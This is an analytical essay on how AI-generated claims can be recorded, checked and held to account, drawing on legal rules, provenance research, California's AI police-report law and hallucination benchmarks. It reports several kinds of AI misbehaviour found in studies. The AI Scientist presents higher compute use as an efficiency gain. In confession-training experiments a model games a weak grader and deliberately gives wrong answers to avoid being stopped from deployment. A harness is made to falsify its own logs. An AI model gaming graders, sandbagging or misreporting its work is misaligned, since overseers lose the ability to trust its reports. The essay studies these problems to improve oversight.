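| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts between sources that the system reported / all such conflicts | 0/2 |
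| Audit effort | Average minutes an expert needs to verify a claim | Requires a timed test |

To test soundness, a program scores how strongly each source implies the claim, from 0 to 1. A citation counts as sound if its score is above a threshold that depends on the field.

The false claim scores fairly well on the first two measures. Its path is complete, and two of the three cited pages contain exactly what the assistant wrote. Dropping the citation to the safety website would raise soundness to 100%, even though that page is the only one with the correct number. Contradiction transparency detects the problem because the website's number differs from the one on the other two pages and the assistant didn't mention the difference. But this works only if the record lists every page the assistant retrieved, including those it didn't cite. None of the four measures counts how many independent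 origins the citations have, so two copies of one mistake still look like two supporting citations.

Rasheed and colleagues want the record to include a system's reasoning because ordinary logs don't show how it reached its conclusion. Their main example is The AI Scientist, a system that plans experiments and writes papers. It was supposed to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network without losing accuracy. Its method used 23% more computation, but the paper it wrote presented the higher accuracy as improved efficiency. The logs showed what had run, but outside evaluators still needed hours to work out what had gone wrong.

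A recorded reason would have made that audit quicker. A model's explanation of its answer may not be the real one, but an auditor can still check whether the stated reason would justify the claim.

The standard's definition of an auditable system also needs some revision. Rasheed and colleagues require that verifying a claim take much less effort than generating it. But they note that an agent can write a report in minutes, so the requirement, if applied strictly, would allow an auditor only a few seconds to verify a claim. It makes more sense to compare verification time with the time a person would need to do the research from scratch.

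The paper proposes these measures but doesn't test them on real agents. In its example, which uses a made-up question, one system scores 0.33 for coverage, 0.25 for soundness and 0 for transparency, while a system with a full record scores 1 on all three. The paper responds to the objection that such records take too many resources by arguing that a program can check them in milliseconds per claim and that reviewing reports by hand can take more resources than writing them. That seems likely for reports people rely on, but the paper doesn't measure the resources needed to build the record.

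### Finding evidence after the answer

*ProvenanceTrace* (Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) describes a three-layer system that links claims to evidence, and reports trials on two kinds of question. The first layer stores the source material, including documents, tool outputs and the agents' logs, in a common format. The second indexes this material by names and keywords, and finds up to five likely passages for each claim. The third splits the answer into single claims and checks them against the passages. For example, a sentence about a company's revenue and net income becomes two claims. Numbers go through a stricter check that compares value, unit and scale, so that a million isn't mistaken for a billion.

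| | Investment advice from eight agents | General questions, checked against Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 840 | 723 |
| Claims checked | 23,093 | 3,082 |
| Searches with a supporting passage in the top five | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Claims with support | 87.4% | 69.6% |
| Average time per run | 85 seconds | 161 seconds |

Saxena and colleagues call the remaining claims (12.6% in the first test and 30.4% in the second) hallucinations. The second figure is probably too high, because some of the questions were as easy as what year the Second World War began, and the search often failed to find any supporting passage. "No support found" would be a more accurate label, for the same reason that a citation checker needs a "pending" result.

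The 87.4% has a different weakness, because the evidence in the investment test included the agents' own data and logs. A claim could count as supported because it matched something an agent had written earlier, even if that was false. The system also looks for evidence after the answer exists, so the passage it finds may not be the one the model used. Such a passage is enough for a reader checking whether the claim is right, but not for someone investigating how an error arose.

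A language model from the researchers' own company graded the results. Nobody checked its grades against human judgements or compared the system with simpler alternatives. Saxena and colleagues present the numbers only as evidence that the design can work. The system took roughly 38 seconds per claim in the Wikipedia test, which is slow for a chatbot but acceptable for a report that someone will sign the next day.

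### When the agent's software writes its own log

A record like the one for the pump claim is only as reliable as whatever writes it. For an agent, that is usually the harness, the software that runs the model and calls tools for it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an outsider can check such a record, and calls it "hearsay" if only its own writer vouches for it. The legal term doesn't quite fit machine output, but the worry about relying on an account nobody can test is the same.

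They first had a model inspect the source code of sixteen agent frameworks. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three kept an append-only log, but the framework wrote it, and the other thirteen had nothing similar. A second model, from another company, gave the same verdict on fifteen of the sixteen and also found none that passed.

Then they tested the hash chain by making one harness write false records during 28 runs. In half of the runs, the harness left out something the model had written, and in the other half it added something the model hadn't. The hash chain verified on all 28 runs. It had worked correctly, because nobody changed the records after the harness wrote them. A hash chain can show that a record is unchanged since it was written, but not that it was true or complete in the first place.

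Records can also be incomplete when nobody intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Omissions like this affected 19 of 28 ordinary runs in one set. A jury can allow for a missing signature on an evidence bag because the blank line is visible, but these logs looked complete, so readers could not allow for what was missing.

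Careful reading didn't solve the problem either. Dai and colleagues took 115 records of coding tasks, changed one item in a copy of each, and gave the originals and copies to different readers.

| Reader | Identified the fault in the task | Called an altered copy altered | Called an original altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 85% | 42% |
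| People, majority of three | not comparable | 37% | 10% |

Claude Sonnet 5 was the best at telling altered records from genuine ones, but it missed half of the alterations. Gemini caught more, but it also flagged two out of five genuine records as altered. The records were still useful, because with only the final code, the models identified the fault in at most 17% of runs. But the models overstated the support for their conclusions. They labelled passages as corroborated that were only the agent's own words or weren't in the record at all, which inflated the corroborated share of their citations by 18 to 55 percentage points.

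Keeping a second log, which Dai and colleagues call a ledger, worked. A separate program recorded every message between the harness and the model, every process the harness started and every file it changed. The harness couldn't write to the ledger. A simple comparison then listed anything that appeared in only one of the two logs.

In the strictest test, the researchers fixed all the rules for this comparison before the runs. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. It flagged missing tool calls in 15 of the 84, but these were not false alarms because SWE-agent had actually dropped the calls. With only 84 records, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 3.5%.

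The comparison rules needed revising. In an earlier test on five log formats, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations but at first flagged 37 of 115 genuine records, mostly because a run's last tool output never goes back to the model. After the researchers widened the list of exceptions, it flagged only one genuine record. They also gave a model the rules and asked it to get false entries past them. The model found one gap, which a one-line change closed.

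Anyone who relies on the ledger has to trust whoever runs it. Dai and colleagues could check the ledger against copies kept by the model's provider, and in the strictest test all 708 calls matched exactly. A company that runs its own model, harness and ledger has no outside copy to compare. It would have to give someone else a copy of its records, or at least their hashes.

Even a ledger that nobody has falsified covers only what passed through the system. In one of the tests, a harness gave the model the same false statement it wrote in its record, so the log of messages contained the false statement too. The log of processes exposed it by showing that a software test had failed. There is no equivalent log for facts about the outside world. If the hospital's staff forgot to record some pump failures, the harness's record and the ledger would contain the same wrong number.

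The experiment used five harnesses and fourteen coding tasks of at most seven minutes each, so we don't know how well the method works for research agents that read hundreds of web pages. The principle should carry over, since a research agent also has to go through a connection that someone else can log.

### California's law on AI-drafted police reports

Keeping a record is already a legal duty for one kind of AI-generated text, police reports. Draft One, a product of the body-camera company Axon, uses the audio from an officer's camera to write a draft report, which the officer edits and signs. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found that the product didn't keep the draft after the officer copied the text and closed the window. An Axon product manager said this was "by design", because the company didn't want to "create more disclosure headaches"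 for its customers. The log recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed an acknowledgement, but not who had written which words.

Some mistakes in such drafts are obvious. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) recounts how a report in Heber City, Utah, described an officer turning into a frog because a Disney film had been playing in the background. It contrasts this with a less obvious mistake, in which a suspect who reached "toward" his waistband becomes one who reached "into" it. It also describes a study by the criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues, in which 92 experienced police supervisors assessed 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One. The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate but could identify them no better than chance. If that result holds up, a supervisor can't be expected to find the AI's mistakes by reading the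 final version.

California's Senate Bill 524, which became law in October 2025, requires police agencies to keep more. The text published by CalMatters (2025) contains these duties:

- The report must name every AI program used and state that "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence."
- The officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true.
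- The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report.
- For the same period, it must keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which video or audio recordings went into the report.

California's *Penal Code section 13663* defines the first draft as the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence". A defence lawyer who obtains both the draft and the final report can compare them to see whether a word such as "into" came from the software or the officer. The draft doesn't count as the officer's statement, which seems fair, since the officer didn't write it.

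The bill's sponsor, the California Public Defenders Association, argued in a press release from the California State Senate that police narratives too often become "the default truth" even when they contain errors. An earlier version of the bill would have required agencies to keep every draft. Later amendments also narrowed the audit trail, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature (2025). Comparing the first and final versions still shows how the final version differs from the first, but not when the changes were made or whether the officer added a detail and then removed it.

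Unlike the record for the pump claim, the record this law requires doesn't include the version of the model, the instructions it received or how the officer checked the draft. The law requires the agency to identify the recordings, but doesn't itself specify how long to keep them. That could be a serious gap, because the recording is the closest thing to a second log, and the first draft can't show what the software left out. Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, points out that a company selling both the drafting software and other police technology has an interest in how reports describe its products. If a draft omitted an embarrassing detail about one of them, only someone who went back to the recording would notice.

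The definition of artificial intelligence is also narrow. It covers systems that draft reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, but it may not cover an ordinary chatbot that an officer types notes into.

Other places have gone further or done less. EFF reports that the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, decided not to accept any police narrative written with the help of AI. SmarterArticles found no law in Wyoming that specifically requires police to keep an AI draft or disclose that one existed. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reports that the Maricopa County Attorney's Office in Arizona emailed police agencies in November 2026 about disclosing AI use.

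### Storage, privacy and legal privilege

Storage is the smallest burden of keeping a record. If the record for one claim takes 20 kilobytes, a million records take 20 gigabytes, less than many phones hold. Saved web pages and video take more. Dai and colleagues' ledger took 2.78 times the space of the records it checks, because two harnesses rewrote the whole file at every step and the researchers kept each version. They estimate that the ledger needs only 1.08 times the space. In Srinivasan and Paramadilok's system, logging every access decision reduced the number of requests the software could handle by 1.9% to 3.0%.

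Privacy is a bigger concern. People often choose to run language models on their own computers for privacy, but Murtuza examined three programs that do this and recovered readable histories of what users had typed. Such histories can contain medical and financial details. A company that saves every prompt creates a similar collection covering all its customers, and thieves can steal it or courts can demand it.

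Keeping only hashes of the prompts may not keep their contents private. If a record contains the hash of a patient's name, someone with a list of patients can hash every name until one matches. Adding a long secret random number to the name before hashing prevents this. A company can also build the hash chain from the hashes of the entries, so that it can later delete a sensitive prompt without breaking the chain. After the deletion, an outsider can still confirm that the entry existed and when, but can no longer read it.

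Lawyers have a further reason to hesitate, because their prompts might reveal which arguments they consider weak. American law protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients, and much of what lawyers prepare for a lawsuit, but whether that protection extends to a prompt can depend on who typed it, why, and who else could read it. A firm could restrict access to its prompts and show outsiders only the final claim, the cited passages, the times and the reviewer's name. Those entries are enough to check a claim about what a published case says. Litigants already do something similar when they withhold a protected document but have to describe it well enough for the other side to contest the decision.

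Axon is right that saving drafts can cause disclosure headaches, since lawyers can demand drafts only if they exist. For a police report, though, disclosure is the main reason to keep them. A missing draft hurts the defendant, who had no say in whether to save it. Hardly anyone benefits from a permanent record of a casual question to a chatbot, and keeping one still reduces privacy. California's approach of keeping the draft as long as the report would be sensible in other fields too. A hospital that buys pumps based on an AI-written comparison could keep the claim records until it retires the pumps, and delete the buyer's unrelated questions much sooner.

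## Getting a model to say which claims it cannot support

Most people who read an AI-written answer never see the record behind it, so it would help if the answer marked its unsupported claims. Witnesses do something similar when they answer "I don't know", and courts have rules about both ignorance and admissions. Developers have started training models to admit what they don't know or got wrong, but models still guess a lot, and some admit to things they haven't done.

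### Personal knowledge for a model

Under Rule 602, a witness needs personal knowledge of a fact to testify to it. In the House Judiciary Committee's text of the rule, the witness's own testimony can prove that knowledge, so a jury can hear a pedestrian say she saw the light turn red. If a friend told her about the light, she has personal knowledge of what the friend said but not of the light's colour. She loses nothing by admitting this, because nobody grades witnesses on how many questions they answer.

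A language model has never seen a traffic light or a pump, so the literal rule would stop it from stating any fact. A looser version would treat the pages and messages in the model's input as what it has observed. The pump assistant could then state that a newsletter gives 1,200 uses, but it could not state on its own authority how often the pumps failed. If a claim came from neither a page nor the user, the assistant would have to tell the reader that it has no source for the claim.

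Warning readers about every claim a model cannot support would be tedious for facts nobody disputes, such as the capital of France. Courts handle the same problem with exceptions. Judges can accept indisputable facts without proof, and experts can give opinions on events they never saw. An AI system could likewise save its warnings for claims that someone might act on.

The rule also needs a stricter standard of proof for models. A witness's own testimony is enough to show personal knowledge, but a model that explains where it got a figure may be inventing a plausible explanation. The log of pages it retrieved is better evidence of where the figure came from.

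### Rules that use admissions and rules that encourage them

Under Rule 801(d)(2), the hearsay rule doesn't stop one side in a lawsuit from using the other side's own statements against it. The usual justification is that people can't reasonably complain that they had no chance to cross-examine themselves. The statement doesn't have to be reliable, and according to the official comment on Rule 602 of the Tennessee Rules of Evidence, it doesn't even need to rest on first-hand knowledge. If the owner of a delivery firm writes "my driver was speeding" in a letter, someone the driver injured can use it even if the owner was at home at the time.

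Rule 804(b)(3) admits statements against interest because they are likely to be reliable. It applies when the person who made the statement can't testify, for example because they have died. The statement must have been so damaging to that person's finances, property or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true. A dead bookkeeper's note admitting to theft is more convincing than a note denying it, because the admission could have put the bookkeeper in prison.

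Both rules use admissions people have already made, which gives everyone else a reason to keep quiet. Other rules are meant to make candour safer. Rule 408 generally prevents the parties from using what they said in settlement talks to prove or disprove the disputed claim. Rule 410 gives similar protection to a defendant's plea discussions with a prosecutor if they don't lead to a guilty plea or the defendant later withdraws the plea.

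Rule 11 of the civil procedure rules protects people who take back a claim. Someone who wants the court to punish an opponent's unsupported filing must first send the opponent the motion asking for a penalty. The opponent then has 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing, and if they do, the motion can't be filed with the court. According to the drafters' notes in Justia's *Rule 11*, this "safe harbor" was added in 1993 because some parties had kept questionable claims under the old rule for fear that dropping them would look like evidence of a violation. The protection doesn't apply when the judge raises the problem, although the judge should still take a correction into account when deciding on a penalty.

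Rule 11 also encourages parties to admit a lack of evidence before anyone challenges them. A party may make a factual claim before it has evidence if the filing specifically identifies the claim as one that will probably have support after further investigation. According to the notes, this does not permit claims with no basis, and the party must stop pressing the claim if no evidence turns up. This is probably the best legal model for an AI-written report, because readers learn which claims are provisional as they read them.

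The two kinds of rule are in tension. A statement against interest is convincing because it could harm the person who made it. If a developer removes the penalty for a model's admissions, or rewards them, the model will make more of them, but the developer will have less reason to believe each one.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

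"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares a model that makes up an answer to a student bluffing in an exam. Most tests score a blank no higher than a wrong answer, so guessing is the better strategy. A random guess at someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while a blank has none. If two models know the same facts, but one admits when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the one that guesses will score higher. A developer who trains for high scores will therefore end up with a model that guesses.

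Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its grading guide suggests that such an answer might score lower than a fair answer containing false information. The peer-reviewed version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues), appeared in *Nature* in May 2026.

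The theory is convincing about what the tests reward. It is harder to tell how much of the guessing the tests cause, because developers also train models on other things. In its review of earlier studies, *PhantomBench* reports that models trained to be helpful tend to answer even when a question has no answer, which could happen without any tests. It also reports that training models to reason makes them worse at declining to answer. This second finding fits the theory better, since such training often rewards a correct final answer.

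Giving the model a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because when the search finds nothing useful, a guess still scores at least as well as no answer.

### When a model should leave the answer out

Kalai and colleagues suggest putting a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, then

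expected score from answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for this case, but its own formula gives 3.)

Suppose the pump assistant assigns a 60% probability to the claim that the hospital recorded 1,200 uses. The expected score for including the number is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the assistant should leave it out. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the assistant should include it.

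| Confidence target | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for a model that is 60% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary scoring) | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

Some exams, including India's engineering entrance exam, also take off points for wrong answers and tell students so in advance. Kalai and colleagues think it is important to tell the model about the penalty too. If the penalty is secret, the best score may go to whichever model happens to be about as cautious as the examiner wanted. Stating it in the instructions lets one model do well at every confidence target by adjusting when it answers. An auditor can then ask the same questions with targets of 0.5 and 0.9. The model should answer fewer of them at 0.9, and should get more than 90% of those right.

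*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) builds a similar choice into training. The prompt states how much credit the model will get for "I don't know", from 0.2 to 0.8 points. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds that credit. One of the paper's tests is AbstentionBench, whose 20 datasets include both answerable questions and unanswerable ones, such as problems with a missing premise, so a model that declines everything will do badly.

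The rule works only if the model's confidence roughly matches how often it is right. Someone also has to choose the target. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm of a mistake, which depends on who is asking and why. A hospital choosing a pump has good reason to want a higher target than someone settling a bet.

A model can also give a less precise answer. In the birthday example, the correct date was in autumn, so "sometime in autumn" would have been true and somewhat informative. The pump assistant could report one hospital's failure rate as about 3% and leave out the number of uses.

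### How often current models decline to answer

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual recall from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, penalises wrong answers by subtracting their percentage from the percentage of right ones. This corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5. At the test's release in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0, so they were wrong almost as often as they were right.

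Scores have risen a lot since then. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard with an index of 67 and answers 79% of the questions correctly. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had an index of 43 and an accuracy of 67% on an earlier version of the leaderboard. If every response counts as right, wrong or declined, we can estimate from these numbers how often each model answered wrong or declined to answer.

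| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 67% | 79% |
| Wrong | 24% | 12% |
| Declined | 9% | 9% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions it didn't get right | 73% | 57% |

The newer model gave half as many wrong answers as the older one but declined about as many questions, so most of the improvement seems to come from greater factual knowledge. When Fable 5.2 did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer more often than it declined. Some of those wrong answers may have been reasonable guesses, because the index favors answering whenever the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. With a target of 0.9, each wrong answer would lose 9 points and the same answers would score 79 − 12 × 9 = −29, although a model told about the heavier penalty might have declined more often.

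The last row of the table is what Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate, and a low rate isn't always impressive. In the earlier version of the leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that size knows the answers to few of the questions, so it must have declined to answer nearly all the others, which makes it safe but not very useful.

*Know2Guess* (2026) tries to measure both kinds of failure in nine openly available models. Of its 1,200 questions, 240 have no supported answer, and the model should decline them. On the rest, the test counts how often a model declines unnecessarily. It also separates "I don't know" from a refusal on policy grounds, since a policy refusal doesn't indicate that the model lacks an answer. The paper doesn't treat a high rate of declining as proof that a model can identify which questions it can't answer.

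### Confessions with no penalty

Declining to answer helps before a model makes a claim. OpenAI has been working on a way to get an admission afterwards. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, in which the model first answers the user and then writes a second output, the confession. There it lists what a good answer should have done, assesses whether its answer did it, and mentions any uncertainties or judgement calls.

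During training, the confession earns a reward only for honesty, and nothing in it changes the reward for the first answer. If the model cheated on the task and admits it, it keeps the reward for cheating and gets another for the admission. Barak and colleagues compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in.

Barak and colleagues argue that a model that cheats on a task will usually find it easier to confess honestly than to cheat on the confession too. Suppose that on a hard programming task, a genuine solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling them. The trick is then more likely to be rewarded. But a model that used a trick can easily show what it did, and a grader can easily check one specific admission. If a false denial would fool the grader half the time, confessing is the better strategy as long as the grader accepts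 honest confessions more than half the time.

They tested this by having a deliberately weak grader judge both the main answers and the confessions. The task was to write sentences with a set number of words, and the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to fool it by writing "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have twelve words. As training went on, the grader missed more of the failures in the main answers. But the confessions kept getting more accurate, eventually reaching nearly 100%, even with the same grader.

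In a later comparison across several kinds of misbehaviour, confession training made a model that had misbehaved considerably more likely to admit that it had failed an objective. It made little difference when the model had behaved well, because the model usually reported this correctly even without the training. Results seemed to get worse on one test, in which the model gave wrong answers on purpose because a score above 50% would have stopped its deployment. It often admitted that the answers were wrong but didn't give the reason. These are the developers' own results, and the method needs testing by others.

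The reward scheme solves the same problem as Rule 11's safe harbour. If admitting a mistake reduced the reward for the first answer, training would teach the model to hide its mistakes, much as Rule 11 made litigants reluctant to drop weak claims before it had the safe harbour. But the scheme is more lenient than the law, because a party who uses the safe harbour has to withdraw or correct the claim, while the model keeps the full reward for its first answer even after admitting that the answer was wrong.

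That may be acceptable in training, where the developer wants information. It isn't enough for someone using the model, because confessions report misbehaviour without preventing it, as Barak and colleagues acknowledge. Once an assistant has admitted that it had no source for the figure of 1,200 uses, the software should correct or remove the number before the report goes to the buyer. Otherwise the buyer gets a false claim and a confession they may never read.

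### Mistakes the model doesn't recognise

Barak and colleagues found that a model was less likely to confess honestly when its mistake came from confusion than when it had misbehaved on purpose. This is unsurprising, since a model can't report a mistake it hasn't detected. It is a serious limitation for factual claims, because many fabricated citations probably come from confusion.

A model also tends to answer only the questions the confession form asks. Barak and colleagues note that it might answer those honestly and still not mention a problem nobody asked about, so they see confessions as a complement to reading the model's written reasoning. In many of their early comparisons, a monitor did worse with the confessions than with the reasoning.

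Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, found a similar weakness in software that tries to detect false answers from outside. They asked two models each question in many wordings and sorted the incorrect responses into three groups:

- In an expressed uncertainty, no wording produces the right answer, but the model admits at least once that it is unsure.
- In a semantic illusion, at least one wording produces the right answer, so the model can reach the fact but doesn't do so reliably.
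- In a confabulation, the model is wrong in every wording and never expresses doubt.

Kim and colleagues then re-evaluated 14 existing methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations. The detection methods flagged expressed uncertainty more often than either kind of confident error, so they were best at finding mistakes the model had already signaled. Confabulations were the hardest errors to correct, and the detection methods tended to miss them.

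About ten rewordings were enough to sort most questions. A user who asks a model about an important claim several times should therefore vary the wording and include one version that invites the model to answer "I don't know". Uncertain answers from the pump assistant to some versions are a useful warning, though consistent answers still prove little.

### Models that confess to things they haven't done

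A model can also confess too readily. In *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute asked models about bad habits that nobody had trained into them. Forty of the questions were about deliberately fabricating citations. Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model from Meta, admitted to this on 8 of them, and two newer Qwen models admitted to it on one each.

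| False admissions, out of 40 questions each | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating citations | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Steering answers to protect animals | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Flattering certain users | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Promoting itself over other models | 7 | 0 | 1 |

Forty questions is a small sample, but the gap is unlikely to be chance because Llama's rate is similar for all four habits. The label "false" is slightly debatable for citations. Ordinary models do sometimes invent references, so an answer admitting to this would be accurate unless it described the fabrication as a deliberate policy.

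Llama answered other questions inconsistently, saying that it had a "hidden objective" but denying that it had a "secret objective". Cooney and colleagues also questioned a version of Llama that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in how graders score answers. It denied having been trained to do this but claimed to have a secret plan to take over the world. It had not been trained to have such a plan, so a reader who believed its answers would have worried about the wrong thing.

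Only some models make false admissions. When asked 11 questions about deliberately underperforming, Llama-3.3-70B made three false admissions and a smaller Llama model made six, but three models from Google and OpenAI made none. Anyone relying on a model's admissions should therefore test that model first, including on cases where it did nothing wrong.

When most claims are correct, a model's false admissions can outnumber its true ones, as can happen with false alarms from citation checkers. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 claims are wrong and a model admits to 40 of them. If it also says it cannot support 20% of the 950 correct claims, it makes 190 false admissions, and only 17% of all its admissions are true. If that rate is 2.5%, it makes about 24 false admissions, and 63% of all its admissions are true. Cooney and colleagues asked about general habits, so their percentages may not apply to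 individual claims.

### Corroborating a confession

Courts also generally require corroboration for confessions. Someone with little to lose might confess to a crime to save a friend. In criminal cases, Rule 804(b)(3) therefore admits an absent person's statement exposing them to prosecution only if corroborating circumstances clearly indicate that it is trustworthy. Under a separate judge-made rule, American prosecutors generally can't win a conviction on a defendant's out-of-court confession alone.

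Since December 2024, federal judges have had to consider evidence outside a confession, both for and against it. Under the committee's note in the Federal Rules of Evidence, this includes whether anything places the person near the crime. Judges must also consider when and why the person confessed. The Colorado Judicial Branch (2025) published committee papers on a proposal to broaden its own rule, which limited judges to the circumstances of the statement itself.

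The federal approach is better for models, because a model can confess to something it never did, in detail and with an apology that may look sincere. Someone can look up the source if the model admits to inventing a citation, or check the log if it admits that it never opened a page. Asking whether the model opened a page is often more useful than asking whether it invented a citation, because the answer concerns what the system did and doesn't require the model to judge whether a claim is true.

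An unconfirmed admission that a claim lacks support is a good reason to check the claim, but not a good reason to delete it automatically, because the claim might be a true warning that a pump fails. The lack of an admission is not evidence that the claim is right.

### Wording for the pump figure

In the invented pump example, the assistant has a copy of the hospital memo, which records 31 failures in 1,000 uses, and two other pages that give the number of uses as 1,200. The assistant's developer could adapt the wording rule from *LaunderBench* by adding a label for claims with no support.

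| Label | When to use it | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The assistant has checked the claim directly, for example by finding the words on the page | "The copy of the hospital's memo lists 31 failures in 1,000 uses." |
| Reported | A named source makes the claim, and the assistant can't check it | "The hospital reports that its Model K pumps failed 31 times. I haven't seen its log." |
| Inferred | The assistant's own conclusion goes beyond its sources | "Hospitals that use the pump in the same way may see a similar rate." |
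| Unsupported | The assistant looked for evidence and found none | "I found no source for the figure of 1,200 uses." |

The first two rows contain the same number of failures but different claims. The assistant can verify what the memo contains because the text is in its input. It can only report how often the pumps failed, because it relies on the hospital's staff for that information. This distinction applies the looser version of Rule 602 and keeps "verified" from suggesting that the assistant has checked the pumps.

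The model can convey these labels in ordinary prose, without a tag after every sentence: "One hospital reports 31 failures in 1,000 uses of the Model K pump, or 3.1%. I read a copy of its memo but not the log behind it. The rate may be similar elsewhere, but that is my inference. Two other pages give 1,200 uses, and I found no support for that number."

The assistant should mention an unsupported figure only if the reader has some reason to care about it. Here the buyer may come across 1,200 on the other pages, so the warning is useful. The assistant should usually leave out a figure that is only its own guess. As with Rule 11, labelling a claim as unproven shouldn't be enough to justify including it.

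The assistant can also apply the wrong label, so the developer should compare a sample of the labels with the log and the cited pages. A buyer can run a simpler test by asking about a pump that doesn't exist. *PhantomBench* found that a model's behaviour on invented concepts reliably predicts its behaviour on rare real ones. If the assistant gives the imaginary pump a failure rate, the buyer shouldn't trust its unsourced figures for little-known real pumps.

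## Making someone answer for each claim

Labels on an assistant's claims help only if someone is responsible for getting them right. Courts assign that responsibility in two ways. One is to require a party who offers evidence to lay its foundation, which means showing whatever the rules require before the jury considers it. A lawyer who offers the pump memo has to show that it came from the hospital, and the other side doesn't have to disprove it. If the lawyer fails, the judge keeps the memo out, and usually nobody is punished.

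Signing a court filing creates a more personal duty. Under Rule 11 of the civil procedure rules, the signature certifies that the signer made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. A judge can penalise a signer who made no such inquiry, even one who sincerely believed the filing's citations were real. The rule also covers people without a lawyer, who sign their own filings. It limits any penalty to what is enough to deter the signer and others in a similar position.

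### What happens after a court finds a false citation

The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal judge in New York decided in June 2023. A lawyer had submitted court opinions invented by ChatGPT, and kept defending them after the judge questioned whether they existed. The judge attached one of them, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", to his sanctions decision, with a watermark telling readers not to cite it. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both imported the text of the fake case along with the decision, including links to its citations, and took a few days to remove it. By June 2026 only one other court had cited "Varghese", in a decision disciplining another lawyer.

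Courts now follow a fairly standard sequence, and the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) is a clear example. The defendant was appealing a sentence that had been lengthened because of his leading role in drug trafficking. The judges became suspicious because the file containing his lawyer's brief was named "CoCounsel Skill Results", after Westlaw's AI product. They then found three quotations in the brief that don't appear in the cited sources.

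1. In February 2026 the court issued an order to show cause, which requires someone to explain why they shouldn't face a penalty. The lawyer had to supply a copy of every authority he had cited. He also had to say who wrote the briefs, whether they had used AI, how they had checked the citations, and whether he had used AI in the lower court.
2. The lawyer responded that a member of his staff had uploaded documents to CoCounsel to produce a first draft. He had worked on that draft for six hours but hadn't properly verified it.
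3. The court found that he had misrepresented the law. One decision that he described as reversing a longer sentence had actually upheld it. The cases themselves were real, but the court held that this did not excuse him.
4. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. His client had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

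The answers to the court's questions resemble the single-claim record described earlier, except that the lawyer had to reconstruct the information from memory afterwards. A log made at the time would have been more reliable.

Admitting a mistake early can help a lawyer avoid a sanction. In *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc* (Choe-Groves, 2026), a patent lawyer in Delaware had moved back and forth between sections while editing an AI-assisted draft and missed a one-page section containing a wrong argument. He told his opponent and then the court. Judge Choe-Groves warned him but didn't sanction him, partly because he had disclosed the errors quickly. His brief also contained no invented cases, so the decision doesn't show that a prompt admission would be enough to avoid a sanction for those.

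The law firm Kegler Brown compares *Farris* with a Seventh Circuit decision from the same week and concludes that courts agree on the duty to verify but not on how harshly to punish a breach.

### Clients, judges and arbitrators

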